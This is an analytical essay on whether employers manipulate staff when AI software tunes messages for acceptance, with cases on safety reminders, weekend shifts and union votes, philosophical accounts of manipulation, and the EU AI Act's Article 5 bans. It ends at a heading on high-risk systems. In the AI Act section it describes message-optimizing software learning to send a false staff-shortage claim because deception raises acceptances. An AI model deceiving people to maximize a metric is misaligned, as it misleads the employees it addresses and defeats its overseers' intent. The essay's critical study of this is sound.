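Checking drafts only for truth would not be enough. Suppose the firm has five accurate sentences about a Saturday shift, covering the pay, the finishing time, the shortage on the team, the fact that this would be the employee's seventh working day in a row, and the right to decline without giving a reason. With all five, 12% of employees accept. Acceptance rises to 14% without the seventh-day sentence and to 15% without the sentence about declining as well, so the software keeps only the other three. A fact-checker would pass all three, although the message now omits the two facts an employee would most want when deciding whether to decline. The employer can prevent this by locking those two sentences and letting the software vary only the rest.

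The hardest case for Klenk is one where the winning message plainly states the hours and pay and leaves out nothing important. One employer might send it because a manager thought staff should know the terms, and another might send the same text because it got the most acceptances. Both groups of employees learn the same facts and decide in the same way, so it is odd to say that only the second group has been wronged. Klenk has a partial answer, which is that the account describes manipulative action and leaves open what it is to be manipulated. The second employer has behaved carelessly towards its staff, even though the result did them no harm this time. That is a reasonable criticism of the employer's procedure, which might pick the message about two remaining places next month, but a weak criticism of this message.

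So tuning on acceptances is better described as a standing risk of manipulation than as manipulation in every instance. Klenk similarly says that people who gain from effective influence have a strong incentive to move from rational persuasion to methods that work better but are morally dubious. Discomfort may make a manager hesitate to send a guilt-inducing email, but software that tries many versions on thousands of people has no such check. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should face stricter standards on deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to each other. That seems right for tuned messages, since an employer can find the most effective version of a slightly unfair message and send it to everyone.

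### The three cases

The five tests give different verdicts on the example firm:

| Test for manipulation | Case A: safety course | Case B: weekend shifts | Case C: union vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes around reason | No | Mainly the earnings message | Messages that work through fear |
| Produces faulty states of mind | Only if a claim is false or the pressure excessive | If guilt or attention is out of proportion | If the fears are exaggerated |
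| Hidden and exploits weakness | Hardly | Yes, in matching appeals to groups | Yes, in how it uses the survey |
| Too little appeal to reflection | No | To some degree | Often, since a vote calls for more reflection |
| Indifferent to reasons | Yes, where software picks the wording | Yes, for all three versions | Yes, where software picks the arguments |

Case A passes four of the tests almost completely. A safety course is compulsory, so there is little to reflect on, and a reminder about a deadline resembles Sunstein's reminder about a bill. It fails only the indifference test, because the software picks whatever wording gets people to finish. Klenk acknowledges the danger of defining manipulation so broadly that it covers too many AI systems, and this looks like an example. Still, the result has some use. The line "your team is the last to finish" may be true and may work, but if a plain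 reminder would do nearly as well, the firm has little reason to embarrass people. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a common view on which manipulation always counts against an action, even when something more important outweighs it. On that view, a firm should use the plain reminder whenever it can.

In Case B the verdict depends on the message. The invitation that states the hours and pay fails only the indifference test. The verdict on the message about teammates depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the team is really short-staffed and who caused the shortage. The earnings message does worst because it uses people's dislike of falling short, directs attention to an arbitrary figure and goes to parents because they give in to it. A false claim that only two places are left would fail every test, though it would be objectionable simply because it is a lie.

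Matching appeals to groups also shows why an employer's choice of test matters. A firm worried about hidden influence would tell parents why they were getting the earnings message, and could then keep sending it. One worried about whether employees can reflect would drop the message, or send it on Monday instead of Thursday evening to give them time to think. One worried about indifference would change what the software counts.

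Case C can involve manipulation even though it looks like the most respectable of the three, with management offering arguments on a matter of public importance. Under Noggle's 1996 test, even an exaggerated warning is not manipulative if managers sincerely believe that a union would harm the firm, since they are not trying to induce a fear that they consider unjustified. Under the objective version, the exaggerated warning is still manipulative. Sunstein's test is also stricter here than in Case B, because employees have more to weigh when voting on who will represent them than when choosing how to spend a Saturday. Among the cases that Sunstein lists for consideration is a campaign advertisement that quotes an opponent accurately but out of context, over frightening music. The email about union dues that leaves out unionized pay is similarly selective, though less dramatic.

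The survey about employees' "concerns" looks like an attempt to listen, but its main use is to find out which worries the next message should target. It fits accounts of manipulation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, in which manipulators hide their intentions rather than the influence itself. Management could fix this by saying on the survey how it will use the answers, although fewer people might then reply.

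Case C also depends on what the software tunes. If managers write arguments they believe in and the software tests only subject lines and sending times, it helps more employees see reasons that managers chose on their merits. If the software chooses the arguments, management is like Klenk's politician, who would have argued the opposite if voters had preferred it.

None of the five tests deals easily with an employee who says yes because of who is asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a patient isn't convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. They count this as manipulation by pressure. An employee who accepts a Saturday shift for the same reason may have received the plainest of the three invitations and understood it fully, since the pressure comes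 from the manager whose name is on it.

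## What does the employer's power change?

An employee may accept a Saturday shift to stay on good terms with a manager, even if the manager's message wasn't manipulative. Some philosophers therefore consider the relationship between sender and recipient as well as the message, and ask who controls the sender's power to influence. In their view, an employer can wrong its staff by having power over their choices that they can't limit, even if each message is harmless.

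### Influence that staff don't control

In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) says that A has alien control over B when A has the power to influence B's life and B does not control that power. The idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, especially the work of Philip Pettit, which counts people as unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. By that standard, a firm that could use its software to persuade employees to work weekend shifts already has too much power if only its own restraint stops it.

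Interference doesn't make a person unfree if it happens on their own terms. In Pettit's example, someone who wants to eat less sugar gives their partner the key to the candy cabinet but can get it back on 24 hours' notice. Schmidt uses the example to separate control from consent, since a person can agree to a power once and then lose all say over it. An employee who ticked a box about "personalized communications" on their first day has consented but kept no control. One who can switch the messages off with a day's notice, without the manager finding out, is more like the person in Pettit's example.

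Schmidt argues that government nudging avoids alien control if it is transparent and under democratic control. A nudge is transparent enough if a watchful person could detect it and understand its purpose with reasonable effort, much as a patient could find out why a drug needs a prescription. Democratic control requires elections and also regulators, courts and interest groups that can contest a policy after it starts. Private companies' nudges typically meet neither condition. Schmidt therefore wants governments to ban some of these nudges, regulate others and counter the rest, as Britain's traffic-light labels do with food packaging. In Case B, a law could require employers to state in every shift invitation that declining has no consequences.

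The earnings message in Case B fails the transparency condition because even a watchful parent can't tell from their own inbox why the software chose it for them.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks the problem goes well beyond nudges. According to LSE's review of her book *Private Government*, she sees firms as arbitrary governments that hide behind the apparent equality of the employment contract. Her *When the Market Was "Left"* explains how people came to overlook this. Egalitarians from the seventeenth century to Abraham Lincoln favoured free markets because they expected most workers to end up self-employed. In small workshops, masters worked alongside their journeymen and could not set a pace they would refuse to endure themselves. Large factories ended that arrangement, but defenders of free markets kept using the old arguments. They looked at how workers enter and leave a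 contract, where the two sides seem equal, while labour radicals looked at what happens during employment.

Anderson's point about the workshop applies to Case B. The executives who decide to tune the weekend invitations will probably never receive the Thursday evening message, so they don't know first-hand what it is like to get one every week.

### Ruehle's argument

The business ethicist Rebecca Ruehle has applied these worries to digital nudges at work. She begins by arguing that employees are in a weaker position than citizens or customers because they cannot vote out the people who design their choices, cannot avoid the firm's software, and have tied their careers, pensions and friendships to the firm.

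Ruehle then describes two harms. The first is manipulation, which targeting makes more effective because software can learn whether a person gives in more easily to peer pressure or to a preset option. The second is indoctrination, in which people come to treat a desire someone else gave them as their own. Ruehle borrows a distinction between wanting something and endorsing that want on reflection. For example, a ride-hailing driver about to go home to their family gets an earnings reminder like Uber's. The driver now wants both to keep driving and to go home, and with time to reflect might well choose the family. The firm has no interest in giving them that time, so it sends the message just as they decide to stop.

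In another of Ruehle's examples, an app awards badges for accepting rides in dangerous neighbourhoods. Drivers ignore the badges at first, then start to enjoy the recognition from colleagues. Finally they regard the badges as worth having, so the firm has changed what they endorse as well as what they want.

These examples illustrate the harms but don't show how common they are. The experiments on the public suggest that personal targeting adds little to a message's effect, and nobody has tested whether months of workplace nudges change what people value. But Ruehle's main complaint is that a firm rules its employees arbitrarily when it continually shapes their decisions without having to give them reasons. That domination doesn't depend on how well any one message works.

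The remedy comes from the philosopher Rainer Forst, who argues that people have a right to justification, meaning that nobody should live under rules that can't be justified to them. That justification must meet two standards. Reciprocity forbids people from claiming for themselves what they deny to others, and generality requires reasons that everyone affected could share.

Ruehle argues that a workplace nudge needs both good reasons and a way for employees to contest them. If reasons were enough, a manager could invent a justification alone and never hear the objection that would defeat it. But a firm can't hold a meeting about every printer setting. Discussion can also hide inequalities of power, and some firms would stage it for show. Ruehle's framework therefore has three parts:

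1. Before introducing a nudge, the employer gives employees reasons that meet Forst's two standards. If they accept the reasons, nothing more has to happen.
2. Employees can demand an actual exchange of reasons at any time, including after the nudge has started. They decide whether the employer's justification was good enough.
3. Employees develop what Ruehle calls meta-autonomy, the general ability to detect attempts to influence them and to change or switch off the ones they don't want.

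The employer must also provide a safe way to object. Ruehle expects the cost of discussions to encourage firms to prepare their reasons properly. If the employer and employees can't agree, they can turn to outside mediators or the courts. The framework rules out nudges that rest on managerial authority alone.

### Does the framework give usable verdicts?

Case A is easy because everyone can share the aim of preventing accidents, and managers presumably have to take the course too. Few employees would ask to discuss the reminders, although the line about the last team to finish might lead some to.

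In Case B the software may produce hundreds of messages, so the firm could not justify each one. It would instead have to justify the rules of the tuning: what the software counts as success, which data it uses and which appeals it may not make. Everyone can share the reason "we need people on Saturday", but parents can reasonably reject the reason "parents tend to give in to this message". Reciprocity leads to the same result, since few executives would let the firm use information about their own children to get them to work a weekend. The framework therefore permits the firm to invite people to work but not to target them in this way. Ruehle similarly expects that a ride-hailing firm forced to justify its income targets might choose to stop using personal data.

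The answer is less clear when employees disagree. If 60% of staff like hearing how their earnings compare with last month's and 40% resent it, both reactions are reasonable. Ruehle suggests letting each employee turn such nudges on or off. That would work only if managers can't see the settings, because an employee who turns off shift invitations may look unwilling to work.

An employer who receives no complaints can't tell whether it has given employees sufficient reasons. Ruehle infers that it probably has if employees could safely demand a discussion and nobody does. But employees may also stay silent because they don't know about the tuning or don't believe that objecting is safe. This is one reason to have a works council or union ask on everyone's behalf.

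Ruehle's framework is more useful for deciding who must give reasons and who may reject them than for predicting the outcome. This is partly deliberate. Ruehle notes that employees might temporarily accept an otherwise problematic nudge if it prevented layoffs, and an outsider could not know this beforehand.

Case C fails both parts. Management is sending the messages to keep control over pay and schedules, a reason union supporters can't share. A body representing the staff would be the natural one to contest the messages, but the campaign is meant to stop them from electing one.

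### "We could have ordered it"

Employers can reasonably reply that they are already allowed to tell staff what to do, so a nudge can be the gentler option. Some management scholars accept nudges, arguing that the aims nudges serve are part of the work agreement. *Nudge Me If You Can!* (Mukerji and Mannino, 2022) defends nudging more generally as a neglected alternative to incentives for making moral progress.

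In Case A the reply is convincing. The firm can order people to take the course and discipline those who don't, and most employees would rather get a reminder than a formal warning. Still, an employee who gets an order knows who gave it, can ask for it in writing and can file a grievance about it. With a tuned message, the firm may get the same result without anyone taking responsibility for the demand.

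The reply fails in Case B because the firm may not order anyone to work the weekend, so its real alternative is to pay more. Suppose a plain invitation brings in 1,000 of the 10,000 employees, and either a better message or an extra $2 an hour would bring in 100 more. The firm would have to pay the raise to everyone who works, which for eight-hour shifts costs 1,100 × 8 × $2 = $17,600 per weekend. Tuning the message brings in the same 100 people without paying employees any of that money. It may be gentler than an order, but the firm is using it to avoid a raise.

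### "They signed the contract"

Employees accept their employer's authority when they take a job, and *How to Evaluate Managerial Nudges* (Rozeboom, 2023) examines how much this allows the employer to do. Defenders of nudges say that a good nudge treats people as rational and autonomous because it helps them decide better. Rozeboom replies that treating people this way can mean either protecting their ability to reason or recognizing their authority to make the decision. A manager may be right that an employee would benefit from the extra money for working on Saturday and still have no authority to decide how the employee spends that day.

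Rozeboom concludes that a managerial nudge respects employees as rational and autonomous only if it is compatible with relating to them as equals. Whether it is depends on which parts of their authority they gave up when they took the job. According to Ruehle, Rozeboom requires that a nudge stay within what employees could reasonably expect when they signed their contracts, and that employees know enough about the firm's nudging to hold the firm accountable. Rozeboom rules out nudges towards healthier eating.

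Employees expect reminders about a safety course. Weekend shifts are a harder case because the contract makes them voluntary, which leaves the decision to employees. They would expect the firm to ask, but few would expect it to study their past refusals so it can ask more effectively.

Reasonable expectations are an unreliable standard, however, because they follow common practice. If most employers start tuning their messages, new employees will expect it, and the practice will become acceptable by that standard without anyone having agreed to it. Ruehle similarly objects that expectations differ and change, and argues that employees should be able to renegotiate the limits often.

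Knowing about a nudge also protects employees less than it seems to. Schmidt cites preliminary evidence that nudges can still work when people know about them, including an experiment in which telling people about a preset option in their advance medical directives didn't make it less effective. Haugh (2017), in *The Ethics of Intracorporate Behavioral Ethics*, disagrees, arguing that nudges work best when people don't notice them, and that drivers may ignore speed-reducing road markings, like the ones Wilkinson defends, once they know how they work. If disclosure leaves much of a nudge's effect intact, employers have little excuse for secrecy, but employees also need some power to stop the nudge.

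### "They can quit"

The economist Robert Sugden has proposed that nudging customers is acceptable when it benefits both sides, and that the market shows which nudges do. For example, customers can pay more at a shop that presents its options well. The same argument for employment would be that people who dislike an employer's messages can work somewhere else.

Ruehle doubts that this works for employees. Applicants can't see a firm's internal messages before they join, nudging is seldom their main concern, and changing jobs is expensive. The cost of leaving also weakens the threat of quitting. An employee who would lose $4,000 in pay while finding a similar job will put up with any unwanted pressure that bothers them less than losing $4,000 would.

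Anderson's history suggests that quitting is a real protection when workers have good alternatives. In late eighteenth-century America, labour was scarce, wages were high and nearly all free workers could set up on their own. Some of Anderson's critics reject the economic assumptions behind the argument about modern firms. A nurse in a city short of nurses does have considerable bargaining power, but even that nurse can't respond to a nudge they haven't noticed.

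### Unions and politics

The three defences are weakest in Case C. Management can't order anyone to vote against a union, because the employment contract gives it authority only over work. Employees who quit also lose their vote.

An employer needs authority over work so that people turn up at the same time and do compatible tasks, but it doesn't need employees to share its views on the minimum wage or on who should represent them. The result of a union election may also limit the employer's authority, so management can't appeal to that authority to justify steering the vote, just as a party to a lawsuit can't use its position to choose the judge.

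Nor is the vote a private matter between the employer and each employee, since the result also binds colleagues who were never persuaded.

Management knows the firm's finances, and employees deciding on a union, or on a candidate who wants tariffs, may want to hear what it expects to happen to their jobs. But on these subjects management is one of several interested parties, which is a reason for it to use only means that the other side also has. It could email all staff if the union can too, but it should not use personnel files to choose which fear to raise with each employee, or send the message in the name of a manager who decides on promotions. If employers' political messages work partly by making people fear for their jobs, as Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's surveys suggest, the employer is relying on its power over those jobs.

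### Testing messages on staff

To tune messages, an employer has to experiment on the people who receive them. Research ethics normally requires voluntary consent, but employees can seldom give it freely, as the European Data Protection Board acknowledges in its guidance on personal data. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the main ethical code for medical research, doctors must have someone independent ask for consent when a patient depends on them.

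The Common Rule, the US federal rules on research with people, allows research without consent under certain conditions, mainly that the risk is minimal, the research would otherwise be impracticable, and skipping consent doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. It mostly covers research that the federal government conducts or funds, so a firm that tests its own emails usually doesn't need anyone's approval.

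A test of two reminders about the safety course would probably meet those conditions anyway. The weekend invitations probably would not, because losing a day of rest is a real burden and the firm could practicably ask for volunteers. A union or an outside researcher could ask employees to volunteer, keep the list of who refused, and give those people the plain invitation. Employees should also be able to withdraw later, especially since a bandit algorithm has no natural end point, unlike a clinical trial.

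Michelle Meyer, a research ethicist, argues in slides titled *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019) that organizations with captive audiences, including businesses, often have a duty to run experiments to learn what their policies do. She told Nautilus in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that without experiments, people have to live with the intuitions of whoever happens to become chief executive or head of a hospital. An employer that sends all its staff the same untested message is also trying something out on them, but it doesn't learn what effect the message has.

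Meyer argues that organizations should find out how their policies affect people. This is a good argument for testing whether a safety reminder prevents accidents, but it gives less support to Case B, where the firm records only acceptances. A firm that appeals to a duty to experiment should therefore also measure the burden the extra shifts place on its employees.

Employees may object to being in an experiment that compares two messages even if they don't object to either message. *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them untested* (2019) summarizes 16 studies by Meyer and colleagues, with 5,873 participants and scenarios from nine areas of life. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomized test of which was better.

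Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn dispute this in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019). They found a problem in the statistics, and correcting it removed the effect in all seven scenarios they tested. In their own research, people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition.

Dislike of one message in a test can look like dislike of experiments. Suppose half the staff rate message A at 4 out of 5 and message B at 2, and the other half do the reverse. Each message averages 3. But if people rate a test by the message they like less, everyone gives the test a 2, even though nobody objects to experimenting.

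Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) replied in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* with five preregistered studies in which the same people judged both the policies and the experiment. Some people again approved of both policies but objected to testing them, so some of the aversion to experiments seems to be real.

Participants in these studies were judging a described situation, but employees who object to a test may have good reason to think that the firm will use the results to press them harder next time. An employer therefore shouldn't conclude that they are being irrational. The employer could answer part of their objection by publishing the results and letting staff help decide which outcomes to measure.

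### Does constant nudging weaken judgement?

Ruehle fears that people who live among nudges will stop questioning them, even if each nudge is justified, and let whoever designs their choices think for them. Friedland, Myrseth and Balkin similarly argue in *Beyond the Brave New Nudge* that people become good at ethical decisions by reflecting on them, while many nudges work by triggering a quick reaction. Someone who gets used to acting for approval or a small reward may stop asking whether the action is right, and may not know what to do when nobody prompts them.

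Most of their evidence concerns fines and payments. When Israeli daycare centres introduced a small fine for parents who were at least ten minutes late, late pickups nearly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A Swedish study of 27 million recycling decisions found that participation fell as payments rose, and studies of payment for blood donation found lower donation rates or no overall gain. But nudges, unlike fines and payments, are supposed to leave incentives mostly unchanged.

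Their comparison of organ donation rules is closer, because it involves a preset option. Countries that presume consent unless people opt out have far more registered donors but about two-thirds fewer living donors, and their total donations don't differ significantly from those of other countries. Friedland and colleagues suggest that the preset option makes people feel less need for personal sacrifice. A simpler possibility is that fewer patients need a kidney from a relative where more organs come from people who have died. Countries also differ in many other ways that could affect donation.

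None of this evidence comes from workplace messages or measures ethical judgement at work. Friedland, Balkin and Myrseth (2024) extend the claim to AI assistants in *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot*. They expect these assistants to be especially persuasive because people tend to trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgement, but they report no new data. The concern is reasonable, though the evidence doesn't show that nudged employees lose ethical competence.

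The claim that employers' nudges make staff more ethical also lacks strong evidence. In 2017, Haugh knew of no significant data showing that they do. Decrinis (2025), in *Curbing Unethical Behavior at Work*, argues that nudges can make employees notice ethical questions they would otherwise miss, for example when they are uncertain or anonymous.

Both sides could be right about different messages. Haugh is fairly comfortable with a statement about honesty that employees must read before they file expenses, because it makes them think about what they are doing. A lunchroom poster of a fire alarm, meant to make people vaguely more alert, is more troubling because it works without their thinking. Friedland and colleagues likewise recommend prompts that slow people down, such as a suggestion to wait before answering a hostile email. An employer who tunes messages for quick acceptances will probably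 use few such prompts, since people who stop to think are more likely to decline.

An employer could test the claim with its safety reminders. It would send them to most employees for two years but never to a randomly chosen holdout group, then stop them for everyone and compare how many in each group finish the next course on time. If 60% of the holdout group finish and only 50% of the others do, the reminders have made people dependent. To test judgement, the firm could present both groups with an unfamiliar hazard that the course didn't cover and see who reports it. By the sample-size formula for A/B tests, the firm needs about 385 people per group to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. A 10% holdout at the example firm would include 1,000 people.

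## When does the EU AI Act forbid it?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices and regulates many others. The bans are in Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, and the first concerns manipulation. An employer's message breaks that ban only if someone uses an AI system, the system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, the technique materially distorts what people do, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The last condition excludes most workplace messages.

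The Act doesn't define a manipulative technique or significant harm. The best guide to both is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), though the guidelines aren't binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, on the grounds that violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. High fines are a good reason for caution, but serious interference with people's freedoms seems to support a broad reading more than a narrow one. The Commission also calls for a high level of protection when it explains which harms count, so a strict authority could find support in the same guidelines.

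### Using an AI system

The ban applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, puts it into service or uses it. In the example firm's case, the software vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A firm that builds its own system is both. The Commission considers a deployer responsible for a banned use even if the vendor's contract excludes it.

The Act also applies when the system's output is used in the EU. If the firm's American office runs the software and sends messages to staff in Spain, the ban covers those messages. It generally doesn't cover messages from the same office to staff in Ohio.

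The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions, so this exemption does not cover an A/B test on employees. A separate exemption covers systems that exist solely for scientific research. A university might qualify for it, but an employer that also uses its software to fill weekend shifts would not.

The condition leaves one large gap. A communications officer who writes two emails by hand, tests them and sends everyone the winner isn't using an AI system, so the ban doesn't apply, even if an AI system would have chosen the same wording.

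### Manipulative and deceptive techniques

The ban covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly for people to notice, and amendments from the European Parliament added the other two. Without those additions, the ban would hardly affect workplace email.

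The Commission says manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. One of its examples is a system that uses a person's data to write them highly persuasive messages that cause significant harm. Apart from the harm, this is close to Case B's earnings message for parents.

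The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't control or resist, so telling employees about the technique isn't a complete defence. In this respect, the ban is broader than the philosophical definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

The prohibition also doesn't require anyone at the firm to intend the manipulation. The Commission points out that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. If the software in Case B keeps sending the false claim that only two places are left because more people accept when they see it, the employer can't defend itself by showing that nobody asked for a lie. Under Noggle's 1996 account there might be no manipulator here, but the Act's test is based on what the system does.

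The Commission exempts incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It treats a language model's accidental false statements in a similar way, as long as users know about the risk, safeguards are in place and the setting isn't a sensitive one such as health or elections. An employer could reasonably call it an accident the first time a model invents a staff shortage, but that is much harder to argue after the software has sent the claim to nine in ten employees because it works. The Commission doesn't discuss this exact situation, but it seems closer to learned deception than to an accident.

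Sending AI-written messages in a manager's name is another risk. The Commission suggests that an AI system used to impersonate someone can count as having the objective of deceiving people, if they are deceived. A manager who reads and approves a message has adopted it, so there is no impersonation. If the software sends hundreds of versions that the manager has never seen, an employee may wrongly believe that the manager personally asked for help on Saturday. This deception is much less serious than a scam that uses a cloned voice.

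### Distorted decisions and lawful persuasion

The technique must also have the objective or effect of "materially distorting" behaviour. This means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. According to the Commission, a minor influence isn't enough, and an informed decision requires knowing the options and their risks and benefits.

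The fact that a tuned message typically changes what only a few people in a hundred do may not protect an employer. The Commission takes its approach from EU consumer law, where the test is how a practice would affect an average member of the group it targets, with no need to prove that it swayed a certain percentage. If a message is highly personalized, authorities can also consider its effect on particular individuals.

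In the earlier example, 140 of 1,000 employees accepted a shift after reading that only two places were left, compared with 100 of 1,000 who got the plain invitation. The false claim changed the decision of only about 40 recipients, but it would have misled any reasonably attentive employee about how scarce the shifts were. That probably satisfies the condition, even though the effect is only four percentage points.

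Accurate messages can also distort decisions. The Commission cites a consumer case in which the Court of Justice accepted that correct information can mislead because of how a company presents it. The same reasoning could cover an employer that accurately describes a shift without mentioning that it would be the employee's seventh working day in a row.

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The Commission says that persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but must be transparent, give relevant and accurate information, and help people judge for themselves. The sender should also explain what the AI system is for and how it works. The Commission also says that persuasion tends to benefit both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

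Consent can also matter. For example, the Commission doesn't consider a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques manipulative if users know about them and freely choose the program. Compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, also counts in the sender's favour.

Few AI-optimized workplace messages would meet this standard in full. Even when a message plainly states hours and pay, employers usually don't explain the software that chose it. Employers and employees both benefit from a safety course, but a shared benefit is less clear for a weekend shift and openly disputed for a union vote. Consent helps little because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely.

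However, the Act prohibits a message that fails this standard only if it also meets all four conditions of the ban. The Commission's description of lawful persuasion is therefore useful to an employer that wants to be safe, but it isn't the legal limit.

### Significant harm

The Commission recognizes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To decide whether a harm is significant, it looks at how severe it is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. A reasonably likely harm is enough, even if it hasn't happened yet. A key question is whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and took steps to prevent it.

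One extra Saturday at work falls far below the Act's threshold of significant harm. The employee loses a day of rest but is paid for it. The Commission classes bruises and temporary discomfort as minor physical harms, and a tiring weekend seems no worse.

Repeated extra shifts are different, because the Commission gives short-term effects more weight when they occur often. Suppose the software finds that one machine operator nearly always accepts a message about short-handed teammates, and gets the operator to work 20 of the next 26 Saturdays. Fatigue could then injure the operator or a colleague, and the ban also covers harm to people other than the recipient. The employer would struggle to call the injury unforeseeable, because the rota shows how many days the operator has worked. This is probably the most realistic way for Case B to break the ban. The employer can avoid it by capping extra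 shifts and having the software stop inviting anyone who has reached the cap.

It is less clear whether many small harms add up to a significant one. The Commission lists the number of people affected as a factor, but says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. On that reading, a message that spoils one evening for each of 10,000 employees is not significantly harmful, however large the total.

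The AI Act's significant-harm threshold also leaves employees with less protection than customers. EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, but it protects people only when they act as consumers. A shop that falsely claims "only two left" to sell a €20 lamp can break that law. An employer that makes the same claim to fill a Sunday shift probably breaks neither consumer law nor the AI Act, although it may break other laws.

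### Does depending on an employer count as a vulnerability?

A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Like the first ban, it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. But an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission considers that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

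Employees depend on their employer for their income, which is an economic situation in the ordinary sense of the words. The Commission describes workers as in a particularly vulnerable position when it explains why the Act restricts emotion recognition at work. A worker's lawyer could argue that this dependence should count here.

The arguments against treating employment itself as a "specific social or economic situation" are stronger. The Commission takes "specific" to mean a legal status or membership of a particular vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or ethnic and religious minorities. Temporary situations such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status can also qualify, but loneliness does not, because anyone may experience it. Having an employer is also too common to qualify. Where EU lawmakers wanted to protect workers as such, they named the workplace, as they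 did in the ban on inferring emotions.

Some employees do belong to a protected group, such as a 17-year-old apprentice, a worker deep in debt, or a migrant whose residence permit depends on the job. If the software learns that people who ask for advances on their pay accept more shifts, and the firm sends them the earnings message for that reason, the firm is arguably exploiting their debts. It doesn't need to have recorded that they are in debt, since the Commission also counts targeting by proxies, such as postcodes that closely match a vulnerable group. The parents in Case B are harder to classify because having young children isn't in itself a disadvantaged economic position, though being a low-paid single parent might be.

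Dependence on an employer can still matter under the main ban on manipulation. The Commission says that exploiting the weaknesses of groups not named in Article 5(1)(b) may count as a manipulative technique. For example, a message to temporary staff that mentions the weekend shift and their contract renewal in the same paragraph could well count.

### Reading employees' emotions

Software could select more effective messages by detecting which employees are anxious, bored or close to giving in. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if nobody is harmed.

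The Commission interprets the workplace broadly, including remote work, contractors and job applicants. Its examples of banned uses include a call centre that tracks employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition, and software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls. Checking staff for burnout or general stress doesn't qualify for the medical or safety exception. A firm may use emotion recognition in personal training only if the results don't reach the personnel department or affect the person's job.

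But the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data from a person's body or movements, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. The meaning of what they write doesn't count. The ban also covers inferring intentions, so the scheduling assistant in Case B breaks it if it judges from an employee's typing rhythm that they are wavering, but not if it judges this from the words "I'm not sure, money is tight this month".

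The Commission takes the limit to biometric data from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", for the sake of consistency. The wording of the ban doesn't include it, and the Court of Justice could disagree with the Commission. The ban is partly meant to address the imbalance of power at work, which is the same whether the employer analyses a face or an email. A language model can also read 10,000 written survey answers far more cheaply than a firm can film 10,000 people.

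However, the ban rests partly on doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Software has to guess less when an employee writes "I am worried". A ban that covered text would also outlaw a simple tool that flags angry emails to the help desk. The Commission's interpretation, which excludes text, will probably hold, especially if courts read the bans narrowly. But for persuasion by message, text is the most useful source of information about how employees feel, and the ban doesn't stop employers from analyzing it.

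### The three cases under the two manipulation bans

| Condition | Case A: safety course | Case B: weekend shifts | Case C: union vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, output used in the EU | Yes, for European staff | Yes, for European staff | Only if European staff are voting |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique, or exploited vulnerability | Only with false claims or heavy pressure | Yes for the false claim about places, arguably for the earnings message | Yes for false claims, arguably for fears picked from the survey |
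| Material distortion | Unlikely | Likely for the false claim, doubtful for the others | Possible, since many claims are hard to check |
| Significant harm | No | Only if extra shifts pile up or the target is vulnerable | Hard to show |
| Banned? | No | Rarely | Probably not |

Case A would be legal under these bans even if the reminders were manipulative. The Commission considers security training that sends fake phishing emails unlikely to cause significant harm. Such training can use manipulative techniques without people's knowledge, but only briefly and for their benefit. A reminder that embarrasses someone into finishing a safety course is milder than that.

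In Case B, the plain invitation does not meet the second condition, so the question of harm does not arise. The false claim that two places remain meets the first three conditions but in most cases not the fourth. An employer can therefore use AI to lie to its staff and change their decisions without breaking the AI Act, though contract, labour or data protection law may still apply.

Case C mostly falls outside the Act because workplace-wide votes on union representation are mainly an American institution. A European version might be a campaign against a list of candidates for the works council. The most likely harm there is economic, and it is difficult to prove. An authority would need to show that the messages probably changed the result and that employees are significantly worse off without the representatives they would have had. Employees also lose some of their say over pay and schedules,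 but the Commission doesn't list that loss among the harms. The Commission does name freedom of association among the rights that the Article 5 bans protect, and it accepts that harm to society can add to harm to individuals, but an authority would still need to show significant harm to someone.

Article 5(1)(g) is relevant to Case C because it bans AI that sorts people to infer their trade union membership. But it too covers only biometric data, so it doesn't apply to software that guesses who supports the union from clicks and survey answers.

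### Is a message optimizer a high-risk system?

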